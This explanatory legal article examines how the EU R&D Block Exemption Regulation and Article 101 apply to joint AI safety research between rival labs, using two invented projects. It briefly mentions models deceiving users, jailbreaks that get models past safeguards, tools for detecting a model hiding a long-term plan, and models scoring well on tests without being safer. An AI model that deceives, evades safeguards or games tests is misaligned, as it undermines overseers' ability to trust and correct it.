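# The EU Research and Development Block Exemption Regulation applied to joint AI safety research

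## What the Regulation does and why AI labs would use it

The R&D Block Exemption Regulation (the Regulation) is a European Union competition rule that lets companies, including rivals, do research together without breaking the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements. The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, adopted it on 1 June 2023 as *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023). It exempts research agreements that meet a list of conditions, mostly about the partners' market shares, their access to the results and the clauses in the contract. The companies themselves check whether their agreement meets these conditions.

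The Regulation matters for AI because the companies that build the most capable models have begun to do safety research together while competing for the same customers. It has no provisions specific to artificial intelligence.

### The ban and its exception

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between Member States and that have the object or effect of restricting competition inside the EU. The Treaty's examples include price-fixing and, more relevant to a research lab, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment".

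Joint research can restrict competition. Suppose three labs each have a team working on ways to read a model's internal computations, and they merge the three teams into one. If the merged team chooses a poor method, no competing team is left to develop a better one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), the companion document on cooperation between competitors, list reduced or slower innovation first among the ways research agreements can restrict competition.

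In the ban, an "undertaking" is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status or funding, so non-profit status does not exempt a lab. The Guidelines use "agreement" to include decisions by industry associations and concerted practices, in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competing with cooperation without reaching an actual agreement. Two safety teams that swap unpublished methods every month may well have an "agreement" in this sense, though that alone does not mean they restrict competition.

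An agreement that breaks the ban is void, and the parties risk fines. Even without a fine, a void agreement would harm a research consortium, because the clauses on who owns the results and who may use them could stop being binding.

Article 101(3) is the way out. A restrictive agreement is nevertheless lawful if it meets four conditions, all of them at once:

1. It contributes to better production or distribution, or to technical or economic progress.
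2. Its restrictions are indispensable to that gain.
3. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
4. It does not let the partners eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The third condition is awkward for safety research because "consumers" here means the partners' customers and later purchasers, while almost everyone benefits when a lab prevents an AI catastrophe. The Commission addressed a similar problem for environmental and social projects in answers published in EuPC's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* (2023). Benefits to wider society count only if they are significant for the product's own consumers, if those consumers largely overlap with the people who benefit, and if the benefits make up for the harm those consumers suffer. AI labs could argue that the overlap is almost total, but they would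 still have to quantify the benefit, which seems hard to do for a disaster that did not happen.

### What a block exemption changes

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption. Council Regulation No 1/2003 ended that system. Companies now assess their own agreements, and whoever relies on Article 101(3) has to prove that its four conditions are met. For a joint research project, this means defining the markets, working out what competition would have been like without the project, and producing evidence on each condition. A competition authority or a court may disagree with the companies' assessment years later.

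A block exemption replaces most of that work. The Treaty allows an exception for a "category of agreements" as well as for a single one, and a 1971 Council regulation lets the European Commission define such categories for research. In the Regulation's recitals, its introductory reasons, the Commission assesses the four conditions once for the whole category. Research cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Consumers can generally expect to gain from new or better products, faster access or lower prices. A list of forbidden clauses keeps out restrictions that are not indispensable. A 25% limit on the combined market share of competing partners guards against the elimination of competition. Below a certain level of market power, the Commission presumes that the good effects outweigh the bad.

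A lab's lawyer can check whether the Regulation exempts a project mostly from the contract and some sales figures. Missing a condition does not make the project illegal, because the Regulation contains no presumption against agreements outside it. The partners then rely on an individual assessment instead.

Some joint safety projects may not need the exemption. Much basic research falls outside Article 101(1), and the European Commission accepts in the Guidelines that cooperation generally has no restrictive effect when the partners could not, on objective grounds, have carried out the project alone. This helps a small testing firm or a university much more than a large AI lab, which usually has its own interpretability and evaluation staff and would struggle to show that it needed its rivals. Large labs are therefore safer relying on the exemption, provided they fit under the market share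 limit.

### Labs outside the EU

Most of the leading labs have their headquarters in the United States, but Article 101(1) applies based on an agreement's effect on trade between Member States and on competition in the internal market, regardless of the companies' nationality or place of business. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the ban to foreign producers because they had put their price agreement into practice by selling to customers in the Community. In *Intel* (2017), it accepted that EU competition law can also apply to conduct whose effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Article 101(1) can therefore apply to labs that sell model access across Europe and agree in California on how to do research.

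Permission under US law would not change this. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with its rivals on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Lehane's statement and the senators' proposal concern only US law.

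Encouragement from governments does not help much either. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which ten AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral promised to develop and follow common technical standards. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed the same text. But under the Guidelines, Article 101 can still prohibit a cooperation that public authorities encourage. The ban ceases to apply only where legislation requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete.

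### The Regulation's dates

The Regulation replaced Regulation No 1217/2010, which had applied since 1 January 2011 (Taylor Wessing, *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements*, 2023). The Commission began evaluating the old text in September 2019 and needed longer than planned, so it extended it by six months beyond the original expiry on 31 December 2022, according to the copy of the extending act on Eurlexa. The new rules took effect on 1 July 2023.

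Agreements already in force on 30 June 2023 that met the old conditions but not the new ones kept their exemption for two more years. That transition ended on 30 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Block Exemptions* page, so a contract template from before 2023 needs to be checked against the new conditions. The Regulation expires on 30 June 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements* (2023). The Commission chose a twelve-year term because research agreements are often long-term, but a ten-year consortium that began in December 2026 would still outlast the Regulation by about a year and a half.

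In its questions and answers, the Commission said that the 2023 text gives more prominence to innovation competition, meaning rivalry in research before there is a product to sell. This change is directly relevant to AI. Companies that do not compete in any existing market may still compete in this way.

### Rivals already do safety research together

The clearest early case was in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. These tests look for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with misuse. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models so that the tests could run, and both published their findings on the same day in August. They exchanged access and results but did not form a joint team or build a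 common set of tests.

In September 2026 the cooperation widened to three companies, though what it involves is much less clear. Lehane said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, but he gave no details, as InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) points out. On the same day OpenAI said that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest list of its planned tasks: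 supporting outside tests before a model's release, writing rules for reporting incidents, spelling out how labs should meet their voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. Little of that is research, and the Guidelines treat standard-setting in a separate chapter. A consortium that both invents tests and makes them an industry standard would have to consult that chapter as well as the one on research and development.

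The talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The difference matters in EU law because a pact to hold back new models would limit technical development, which the Treaty lists as an example of anticompetitive conduct. The Regulation could not exempt a bare promise to hold back, because that is not joint research. Some competitors distrust even safety cooperation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, as InfoCom also reported.

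OpenAI and Anthropic also issued a joint statement on 5 December 2026. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the companies' experts had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they were speeding up safeguards against misuse of their models, had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. Based on public information, they coordinated the announcement but did not do the research together. A joint announcement is not a research agreement, so the Regulation would not cover it.

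AI labs also work on shared evaluation methods through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and is taking comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

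### Two invented projects

None of these cases comes with a public contract, so the Regulation's conditions are easier to follow on made-up ones.

In the *interpretability project*, Labs A, B and C and University U develop methods and software for tracing a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. In the *evaluation project*, the same labs and testing firm E develop test methods and a shared test suite for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network. Firm E has real counterparts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gives them access to internal models and systems. The invented project goes further because E works with three competing labs at once.

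The market shares are invented too. In AI models, A has 30%, B 15% and C 8%. In testing tools, E has 12% and B has 6%, while A and C sell none. B therefore competes with A and C in AI models and with E in testing tools.

A lab's lawyer has to answer these questions for either project, and answering them in order saves work. For instance, if no partners compete in the sense of the second question, the market share limit in the third does not apply.

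1. Is the project research and development as the Regulation defines it, and do the partners do the work jointly or does one pay another for it?
2. Does more than one partner supply, or could it realistically supply within three years, something that the results could improve, substitute or replace?
3. If so, is their combined market share 25% or less?
4. If one partner only pays, what other research on the same products or technologies does it finance?
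5. Does the contract give every partner full access to the final results, and to any existing secret know-how that it cannot do without when using them?
6. Will the partners produce, sell or license the results together, and how long does the exemption then last?
7. Does the contract contain a clause that costs the whole agreement its exemption, or one that loses only its own?
8. If a condition fails, or an authority withdraws the exemption, does the agreement pass an individual assessment under Article 101?

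## Checking that the project is a research and development agreement

The Regulation exempts only research and development agreements, so a lab's lawyer has to establish that the project is one before looking at market shares or clauses. Article 1(1) covers agreements on joint research, on paid-for research (one party finances work that another carries out), and on the joint use of results from earlier research by the same partners. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, any other kind of research cooperation needs an individual assessment.

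A project between rival labs is a research and development agreement if the labs do research, do it jointly, and intend it to produce a product, technology or process.

### What counts as research

The Regulation defines research and development broadly. The definition includes work aimed at gaining know-how about products, technologies or processes, as well as theoretical analysis, systematic study and experiments. It also covers prototypes, facilities up to demonstrator scale, efforts to obtain intellectual property rights in the results, and "technical testing of products or processes". Most of what a safety team does fits this definition. For example, investigating why a model gives deceptive answers is systematic study, and editing the model's internal computations to see whether the deception stops is an experiment.

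Labs often publish their safety research, and a joint project should count as research and development even if the partners publish everything, as long as it involves theoretical analysis, systematic study or experimentation. The definition lists these activities alongside the search for know-how, which the Regulation defines as *secret* practical information. The Commission also expects universities to join research agreements, and universities usually want to publish.

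According to recital 16, the Regulation can exempt research that is not closely related to a specific product or technology, or that has no specific objective yet. A good deal of interpretability research is still at that stage.

The definition of research and development extends only to demonstrator scale. In the evaluation project, developing the test suite is research, but once the suite works, running it on every new model looks more like applying a finished technology, which the Regulation calls exploitation of the results. The Regulation can also exempt joint exploitation, but with extra conditions and a time limit, so the contract should state where development ends and routine testing begins.

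### Whether a test method is a technology

A contract technology is a technology or process that arises from the research. A contract product is a good or service that arises from the research or is produced by applying the contract technology. In the interpretability project, the method for tracing a model's computations is a contract technology and the software is a contract product. If Lab A uses the tracing method while training its next model, that model is arguably a contract product too, because A produced it by applying the contract technology. The partners would then have to think about the market for AI models as well as the market for interpretability tools.

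The evaluation project is harder to classify because the Regulation does not define "technology" or "process". The phrase "technical testing of products or processes" makes testing a research activity, but it does not establish whether a new method of testing counts as a result, which the partners also need to know.

A method for measuring whether a model can break into a computer network very probably counts as a process, in the ordinary sense of the word, because it is a fixed series of steps: choose the tasks, give the model its tools, run each task many times and score the attempts. Software that automates these steps is a product. A test suite is also a technological research tool, and the European Commission says in its 2026 guidelines on technology licensing that licensing such a tool for further research is closer to a research agreement than to an ordinary technology licence.

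Research into which test scores indicate real danger is still research, but a promise not to release any model that scores above a certain level is a rule about how the labs will behave, and it produces no technology. Partners who want both should put the promise in its own document and assess it separately.

### When the work is joint

The Regulation recognises three ways of doing research jointly:

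- A joint team, organisation or company does the work.
- The partners together entrust it to a third party.
- The partners divide it among themselves in any way they like, provided that each of them does some of the research.

University U and the labs could, for example, put their researchers in one team. Or Lab A could work on the theory, Lab B write the software, Lab C run experiments and U check everyone's findings. The partners can divide the work very unequally, but each must do some of it. If C only sent money, it would be a financing party, and the rules on paid-for research would apply.

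The definitions do not address the case where C contributes only access to its model or computing time. C is not obviously doing research, and whether it is financing any is debatable. The cautious solution is to have a few of C's own researchers run some of the experiments, which takes little effort.

Whether the research is joint or paid-for depends partly on whether Firm E signs the research agreement. If the labs together hire E as an outside contractor, they have entrusted the work to a third party and the research is joint. If E is a party to the agreement and the labs only pay for the work, it is paid-for research. In the hypothetical evaluation project, the labs develop test methods alongside E, so the research is joint.

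Labs that set up a joint company should also check whether it will be a "full-function" joint venture, meaning one that operates as an autonomous business. The Guidelines do not cover these ventures because their creation falls under EU merger control. A joint institute that only does research for its parents would normally not be full-function.

### Six common forms of safety cooperation

| Cooperation | Is it research? | Is it joint? | Does a product, technology or process result? | Is it a research agreement? |
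|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint interpretability team | Yes | Yes | Yes, methods and software | Yes |
| Shared test suite | Yes, if the partners develop it rather than adopt existing tests | Yes, if each partner does some of the work or a joint body does it | Very probably | Very probably |
| Labs testing each other's models | Yes | Doubtful | Usually only findings | Usually not |
| Jointly signed position paper | No | The writing is | No | No |
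| Standing working group | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | The group is not, but its projects can be |
| Plain exchange of incident data | No | No | No | No |

Agreements between labs to test each other's models are the most borderline. Testing is research under the definition, and two labs arguably divide the work between them when each tests the other's models. The argument that these agreements qualify is weakest on the result, because the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic produced findings about particular models rather than a method both companies could keep using.

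A contract that the two companies discussed in September 2026 looks similar. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they were close to an agreement. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, it would be legally binding and give each company access to the other's commercial models through the API that software developers use. Neither would keep the other's data. The companies would exchange access for testing, with no common research programme. If they added a plan to develop better tests together, the Regulation would be much more likely to apply. They would then have to word the promise not to keep each other's data carefully, because the Regulation requires every partner to have access to the final results.

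A position paper usually needs no exemption, because stating an opinion does not restrict what anyone does. A promise in the paper to hold back new models would need an exemption, but the Regulation could not provide one. If the paper reports experiments that the labs ran together, the experiments are the joint research and the paper is only the write-up.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which its members signed in March 2025, is an example of a data exchange. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model), and dangerous capabilities (such as help with developing biological weapons). Each company passes on what it already knows. The members may well learn a lot, but exchanging this information is not joint research, and the Guidelines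 cover information exchange in a separate chapter.

Sharing can turn into research, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that the Forum used the sharing agreement to develop resources on "dual-use" prompts, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. If several members went on to develop a new filter for such prompts, that project could be a research agreement with its own contract. The contracts should also keep different kinds of sharing apart. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that mixing them up produces mechanisms that suit none of their purposes.

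Researchers on a real joint project also exchange sensitive information. If the research agreement falls outside the ban because its effects on competition are neutral or positive, the European Commission accepts in the Guidelines that the exchange does too, provided it is objectively necessary for the research and proportionate to its aims. The interpretability team may need to know how each lab's model is built, but it does not need release dates, prices or customer lists. Exchanging those would require a separate assessment under the chapter on information exchange.

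### Umbrella bodies and framework agreements

A working group can do joint research, and the Guidelines mention technical cooperation in working groups as one of the looser forms of research cooperation. But many groups begin with a general framework and choose projects later. The Commission addresses this situation in Example 4 of the Guidelines.

In the example, three leading renewable energy companies set up a research partnership. They agree on a common long-term research agenda and write it into a memorandum of understanding, which covers objectives, governance and monitoring. The memorandum also provides for compensation when one company wants to exploit results of the others' research. The research will take place later, under separate agreements for individual joint and paid-for projects.

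The Commission concludes that the memorandum is not a research and development agreement, because it does not relate to specific projects, so the block exemption does not apply to it. Without specific projects, nobody can tell whether the three companies compete for the purposes of the memorandum, so it does not restrict competition within the meaning of Article 101(1) and does not need the exemption. The companies' competitive relationship becomes relevant when they sign the project agreements, which can qualify for the exemption.

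The Frontier Model Forum resembles this partnership in some ways. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) gives its tasks as identifying best practices and standards, supporting science and helping members share information. The Forum also lists standing workstreams on AI and biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and frontier frameworks, which are companies' plans for managing the most severe risks. Membership in the Forum or a workstream is not a research agreement, so it does not exempt whatever members decide to do there. If three members want to develop a test together, they need an agreement that sets out the partners, the research and the intended results, and they must check it against the Regulation.

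Example 4 offers umbrella bodies limited reassurance, because the memorandum fell outside the ban on account of being so general. A charter in which members gave up their own evaluation research would be specific enough to restrict competition, and it might still not count as a research agreement. Example 4 also gives no guidance on activities that the Forum carries out but the renewable energy partnership did not, such as sharing threat information and working on standards.

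The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is further from a research partnership. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the draft executive order behind that plan did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Private companies would therefore be agreeing on rules for themselves, and the Regulation would not exempt the body's charter. It could still exempt a particular project inside the body, such as joint work by researchers from several labs on a new test method.

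### Intellectual property clauses and licences to outsiders

Research contracts nearly always contain clauses on patents, copyright and know-how. Lab B may own a patent on a tracing technique that the interpretability team needs, and University U may have to transfer its copyright in the new software to a joint company. Article 2(3) extends the exemption to such clauses on three conditions:

1. The rights go to one or more of the partners, or to a body they set up to do the research or exploit the results.
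2. The clause is directly related to the agreement and necessary for carrying it out.
3. The transfer or licence is not the agreement's primary object.

Lab B's patent licence to the team easily meets the conditions. A clause letting Lab A use Lab B's unrelated training code in its own products would fail, because the project does not need that clause. A large technology licence with a token research programme attached would also fail, because the licence would be the agreement's primary object.

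The partners may agree in the research contract on how they will license the results to other companies, but the Regulation does not cover the licences themselves, because the outside companies are not parties to that contract. Such a licence may qualify for a separate block exemption for technology transfer, which applies when one company lets another use its technology to produce goods or services.

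The Guidelines still refer here to Regulation 316/2014, which expired on 30 April 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026) replaced it the next day and runs until 30 April 2038. Licences already in force on 30 April 2026 that met only the old conditions stay exempt until 30 April 2027. The new regulation sets a combined market share limit of 20% for competitors, lower than the 25% limit for research. Companies that do not compete may each have up to 30%. If Lab A licensed the tracing method to an outside lab that used it to build competing AI models, A's 30% share of AI models would alone exceed the 20% limit.

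The exemption also covers only licences between two companies, so it would not apply if Labs A, B and C and University U jointly licensed their software to a fifth party. The Commission says it will apply the same principles by analogy to licensing agreements with more parties, but it has separate guidance for technology pools, in which several owners license their technologies as a package. A consortium that licenses its results together with the partners' older patents could well be running a pool.

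Which rules apply to an outsider's licence also depends on what the outsider does with the technology, as the European Commission explains in the 2026 licensing guidelines:

- **Building it into a product or service.** The technology transfer rules apply. They also apply if the outsider adds significant value to the software by modifying it.
- **Using it for further research.** The Commission generally applies the principles of the research Regulation and chapter 2 of the Guidelines, even to a mere licence for a research tool.
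- **Reselling or distributing the software.** The rules for supply and distribution agreements apply by analogy.

Safety researchers often want to give their tools away. A free public release on the same terms for everyone contains few restrictions, if any, that would need an exemption.

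## Checking whether the labs count as competitors

The Regulation treats companies as competitors if they supply, or are likely to start supplying, something that the results of their joint research could improve, substitute or replace. Selling AI models to the same customers therefore does not by itself make Labs A, B and C competitors. Suppose they jointly developed a quieter fan for data centres. If none of them sold fans or was likely to start, they would not be competitors for that project. Firm E has never built an AI model, but it competes with Lab B in the evaluation project because both sell testing tools.

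This test decides whether the 25% limit on combined market share applies. A, B and C together have 53% of the market for AI models, which is well over the limit, while B and E together have 18% of the market for testing tools. A lab's lawyer therefore has to work out which existing products the research could improve, which is often unclear for safety research.

### Actual and potential competitors

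The Regulation uses the term "competing undertaking" for both actual and potential competitors. It defines an actual competitor as one that already supplies, in the relevant geographic market, a product, technology or process that the results of the joint research could improve, substitute or replace.

The word "supplies" matters because labs build many safety tools only for their own use. A lab that runs its test suite only on its own models does not supply the suite to anyone, so the suite does not make the lab an actual competitor of a testing firm.

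It is less clear whether offering a free tool counts as supply. The Regulation does not define supply, and partners normally calculate their market shares from sales value, which suggests that the Commission mainly had paid products in mind. But partners without sales figures may use other reliable information, such as research spending, so a free tool could still count. Labs also bundle tools with their models. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added an Evals API to its developer platform so that customers could test how well models handled their own tasks. A lab with a product like that probably supplies testing tools, even if it makes its money from the models.

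Each partner also includes its connected undertakings, which are companies linked to it by control, such as a parent, a subsidiary or another subsidiary of the same parent. If Lab A's parent sold evaluation software through its cloud business, Lab A would count as a supplier of testing tools. An investor with a minority stake is not connected to a lab just because it has invested a lot. To be connected, it would need more than half the votes, the power to appoint most of the board, or the right to manage the lab's affairs.

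A lab is a potential competitor if it does not yet supply such a product but, without the research agreement, would probably make the investments needed to supply one within three years. A theoretical possibility is not enough. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, the decisive question is whether each partner has the means to supply the product independently of the others and is likely to take the necessary steps.

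Lab A almost certainly has the means to launch a testing product, because it has the researchers, the models and the computing power. The main dispute would be over whether it is likely to do so. The Guidelines list relevant evidence such as a firm intention to enter the market, preparatory steps, and how companies already in the market see the newcomer. A product plan or a trial with a few customers would count against A, and a document in which Firm E's managers treat A as a coming rival might too. A vague remark by an A executive that evaluation "could be a business one day" should not be enough, because a mere wish to enter is insufficient under the Guidelines.

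The comparison is with what A would have done without the project. Planning to sell the software that the partners develop together does not show that A would have developed and sold something similar alone.

University U is unlikely to be a competitor. In one of the Guidelines' examples, a pesticide producer pays a university to improve an ingredient. The university has strong research capabilities in pesticide ingredients, but the Commission concludes that the two do not compete because the university neither produces nor sells such ingredients. U should still check whether it controls any spin-off companies that sell testing or interpretability software.

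### Improving a product, replacing it or creating new demand

The European Commission distinguishes between these possibilities in the Guidelines:

- An improved or substitute product is interchangeable with an existing one and belongs to the same market.
- A replacement meets the same demand but belongs to a different market. The Commission's example is the compact disc, which replaced the vinyl record.
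- Some products create a new market by meeting a new demand, such as a vaccine against a virus for which no vaccine existed before.

The partners fall outside the competitor test only if their research would create new demand. A radically new method can still be subject to the market share limit, because it may replace an existing product, as compact discs replaced vinyl records. If the partners aim to replace an existing product, they calculate their shares in the market for that product, even if the replacement will be very different.

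Many current safety tests infer from a model's answers whether it is deceptive. An interpretability tool that detected deception directly in the model's internal computations would work differently, but a customer might buy it for the same reason. It would then be a replacement for the older tests. In the vaccine example, people wanted protection from the virus before any product on the market provided it. So the partners should ask whether any existing product meets the need, rather than whether anyone already worries about the problem.

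### When the market share limit does not apply

Article 6(2) lifts the limit when the partners are not competing undertakings. The Guidelines give three situations in particular:

1. Only one of the partners is an actual or potential competitor.
2. The research concerns a product or technology that would create entirely new demand.
3. When the partners sign, the research is not yet closely related to a specific product or technology.

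The third situation reflects recital 16, which extends the exemption to research "not closely related to a specific product, technology or process".

The list is not exhaustive. If outside firms sell interpretability software but none of the partners sells it or would soon do so, the partners are not competitors and do not need to argue that the demand is new. Outside firms' products matter when deciding whether a product is new, but the competitor test depends only on what the partners supply or would soon supply.

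The limit applies again as soon as two partners compete in one relevant market, even if the others do not. In the evaluation project, it applies to A and C even though they sell no testing tools, because B and E sell them.

### Three readings of what safety research improves

Whether the two invented projects have to meet the limit depends on what their results could improve:

| What the results could improve | Interpretability project (A, B, C and U) | Evaluation project (A, B, C and E) |
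|---|---|---|
| The AI models themselves | A, B and C compete and exceed the limit | A, B and C compete and exceed the limit |
| Testing or interpretability tools already on sale | Only B sells such tools, so there is no limit | B and E compete but are under the limit |
| Nothing yet, because the research is too early | No limit | No limit, but the reading is hard to defend |

More than one reading can apply to the same project, so the partners cannot choose the one that suits them. If the evaluation project improved both testing tools and AI models, the partners would have to stay within the limit in both markets, and they would exceed it in AI models.

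### The results improve AI models

A simple argument supports this reading, which is the dangerous one for the labs. Customers prefer models that are less deceptive and harder to hijack. The Guidelines treat quality as a parameter of competition, so research that makes models safer would seem to improve the labs' main product.

The European Commission explains that an "improved" product is one that is interchangeable with the existing product. Nobody would buy a program for tracing a model's computations instead of a chatbot, so the program is not an improved AI model. But as the previous section explained, a model that Lab A trains with the tracing method may be a contract product "produced by applying" the contract technology. That model is certainly interchangeable with Lab A's current one.

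The best evidence for this reading would therefore be a lab applying the method in production, for example by using the tracing method during training to remove a tendency to deceive, or by editing a model's internals before release. A project plan that promises better scores on the next model, or a marketing claim that the research made a commercial model more reliable, would also support it.

If the labs used the method only for inspection, that would count against the reading. Anthropic used interpretability methods this way in September 2025, when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 as part of its pre-release safety assessment. A car that passes a brake test is not obviously "produced by applying" the test. However, a lab that finds a fault usually wants to fix it, and if the method guides the repair, it starts to look like part of production. There is no clear line between inspection and production,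 and neither the Regulation nor the Guidelines draws one for software that developers train, test and retrain.

In an example in the Guidelines that favours the labs, two engineering companies work together to improve a vehicle component, which will make cars use less fuel. The Commission counts only their shares of the component market, 15% and 20%, although the cars also improve. By analogy, joint research on a safety tool would concern the market for safety tools. The analogy is incomplete because the engineering companies apparently make only the component, while A, B and C make both the safety tool and the AI models it improves.

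The labs could also point to the block exemption for specialisation agreements, in which companies divide up or share production. The Commission adopted it on the same day as the research Regulation. If the partners in a specialisation agreement use a product in-house as an input for another product, the relevant markets expressly include the market for that other product. The research Regulation's market definitions contain no such rule. This suggests that using a joint testing tool in-house does not automatically make the market for AI models a relevant market, but the labs would still face the argument that a model trained with the joint method is itself a contract product.

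Under the Guidelines, when an agreement outside the block exemption concerns a component, the market for the final product is relevant only if the component is technically or economically key and at least one partner has market power over the final product. An authority might find this rule useful by analogy, but it is not part of the competitor test.

A contractual promise never to use the results in training would protect the labs less than it seems to, because the definition of a competitor refers to products *capable* of being improved, whatever the partners intend. However, the Guidelines also refer to what an agreement "aims" to improve when they explain how to calculate market shares. The promise could also conflict with the requirement to give every partner full access to the results, and it would often defeat the purpose of the research. The more directly a safety method makes commercial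 models safer, the harder it is for large labs to develop it together under this exemption.

The evaluation project is in a better position because its tests produce scores and reports, and each lab decides separately how to respond to them. Its position weakens if the labs train models on the shared test tasks, because the suite then becomes a tool for building models. Evaluation researchers have a separate reason to avoid this, since a model trained on the test tasks may score well without being safer.

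### The results improve tools already on sale

On this reading, the relevant products are the testing and interpretability tools that customers can already buy. Some evidence supports this reading. OpenAI's agreements with four independent evaluators, described in the first section, show that outside organisations already do evaluation and interpretability work for a leading lab. One of the four, Goodfire, had launched a commercial interface called Ember in December 2024, which let customers inspect and steer the internals of some openly available models.

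The reading fits the evaluation project closely, because B and E both sell testing tools and the partners are developing a test suite that a customer might use in place of those tools. B and E are therefore competing undertakings, but their combined market share is below 25%.

In the interpretability project, B is the only partner that sells testing tools. If the tracing software replaced some of those tools, only one partner would be a competitor, so Article 6(2) would apply. If A was planning its own testing product, A and B would both be competitors, and the market-share limit would apply instead. The partners would still be well within it, since B has 6% and A has no sales yet.

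This reading would fail if the partners' existing tools were purely in-house, or if the joint software did something that no product on the market does. A prototype that runs only on one lab's private models would also be a poor substitute for a tool that works on many models, at least until someone adapts it. Escaping this reading helps the partners only if the project doesn't turn out to improve AI models instead.

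The partners might go further and argue that their software creates entirely new demand. That is difficult to argue for a general interpretability tool, because a company has already sold Ember as a way to look inside models and change their behaviour. The argument is stronger for a narrower tool with no predecessor, such as one that could show whether a model was hiding a long-term plan. Even then, an authority could object that existing tests for deception serve the same demand, so the new tool would replace existing products, as the compact disc did, rather than create new demand, as a first vaccine does. The Guidelines do not explain how broadly to describe a demand. If it were described as "finding out whether a model is safe", almost nothing would count as new.

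### The research is too early for any product

Fundamental interpretability research mainly tries to understand models, for example how neural networks represent concepts or whether different models learn similar internal structures. The results might eventually help with training, testing, regulation or neuroscience. This is close to what the European Commission calls early innovation efforts in its Guidelines, meaning work whose results may serve several purposes and feed into various products in the longer term.

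Some joint AI safety research may be basic research, which often needs no exemption. The Guidelines define basic research as work done primarily to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts. Early innovation can be closer to practical use because it may be directed towards a particular application. Under the Guidelines, it can then restrict competition.

An open research question, experiments on small models, or results published as papers would each support treating the project as early research. A software release date, a commitment to deploy the method on a named model, or a product manager on the steering committee would each count heavily against it. The interpretability project is currently a mixed case because the partners want both methods and software.

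One solution is for the partners to sign one agreement for the science and a later one for the software, checking again whether they are competitors before starting the second. This is sensible if the work comes in two stages, but the division will be unconvincing if the same team is already writing the software while the science agreement runs.

The partners apply the market share rules as of the date they sign, and the Guidelines describe early research by its state at that time. This helps the partners if a project unexpectedly leads to a product three years later, because it was still early research when it began. They would be wise to keep the original research plan as evidence. A later amendment that adds a product to the project could well count as a new agreement, though the Guidelines do not say so.

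The contract also can't be too vague, because a general framework with no specific projects is not a research agreement, as the renewable energy example in the previous section showed. It should set out the research question, the experiments and who will do them, while leaving open what the results will be useful for.

The evaluation project hardly fits this reading, because a shared suite for testing dangerous abilities has a specific use and the partners intend to use it soon. Research on the underlying science, such as how to tell whether a test score predicts real-world danger, fits it better.

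The early-research reading is strongest for fundamental interpretability, the tools reading for test suites and interpretability software that labs use to inspect models, and the model reading for methods that labs build into training. Most projects will probably have elements of more than one. A lawyer should look for the training element first, because it is the only one that takes the labs over the limit on the example shares.

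### Rivals in research alone

Suppose A, B and C each have an interpretability team trying to be the first to explain how models plan ahead. Nobody sells a product that does this, and the research is years from producing one. The labs are not "competing undertakings" under the Regulation, even though their teams are rivals.

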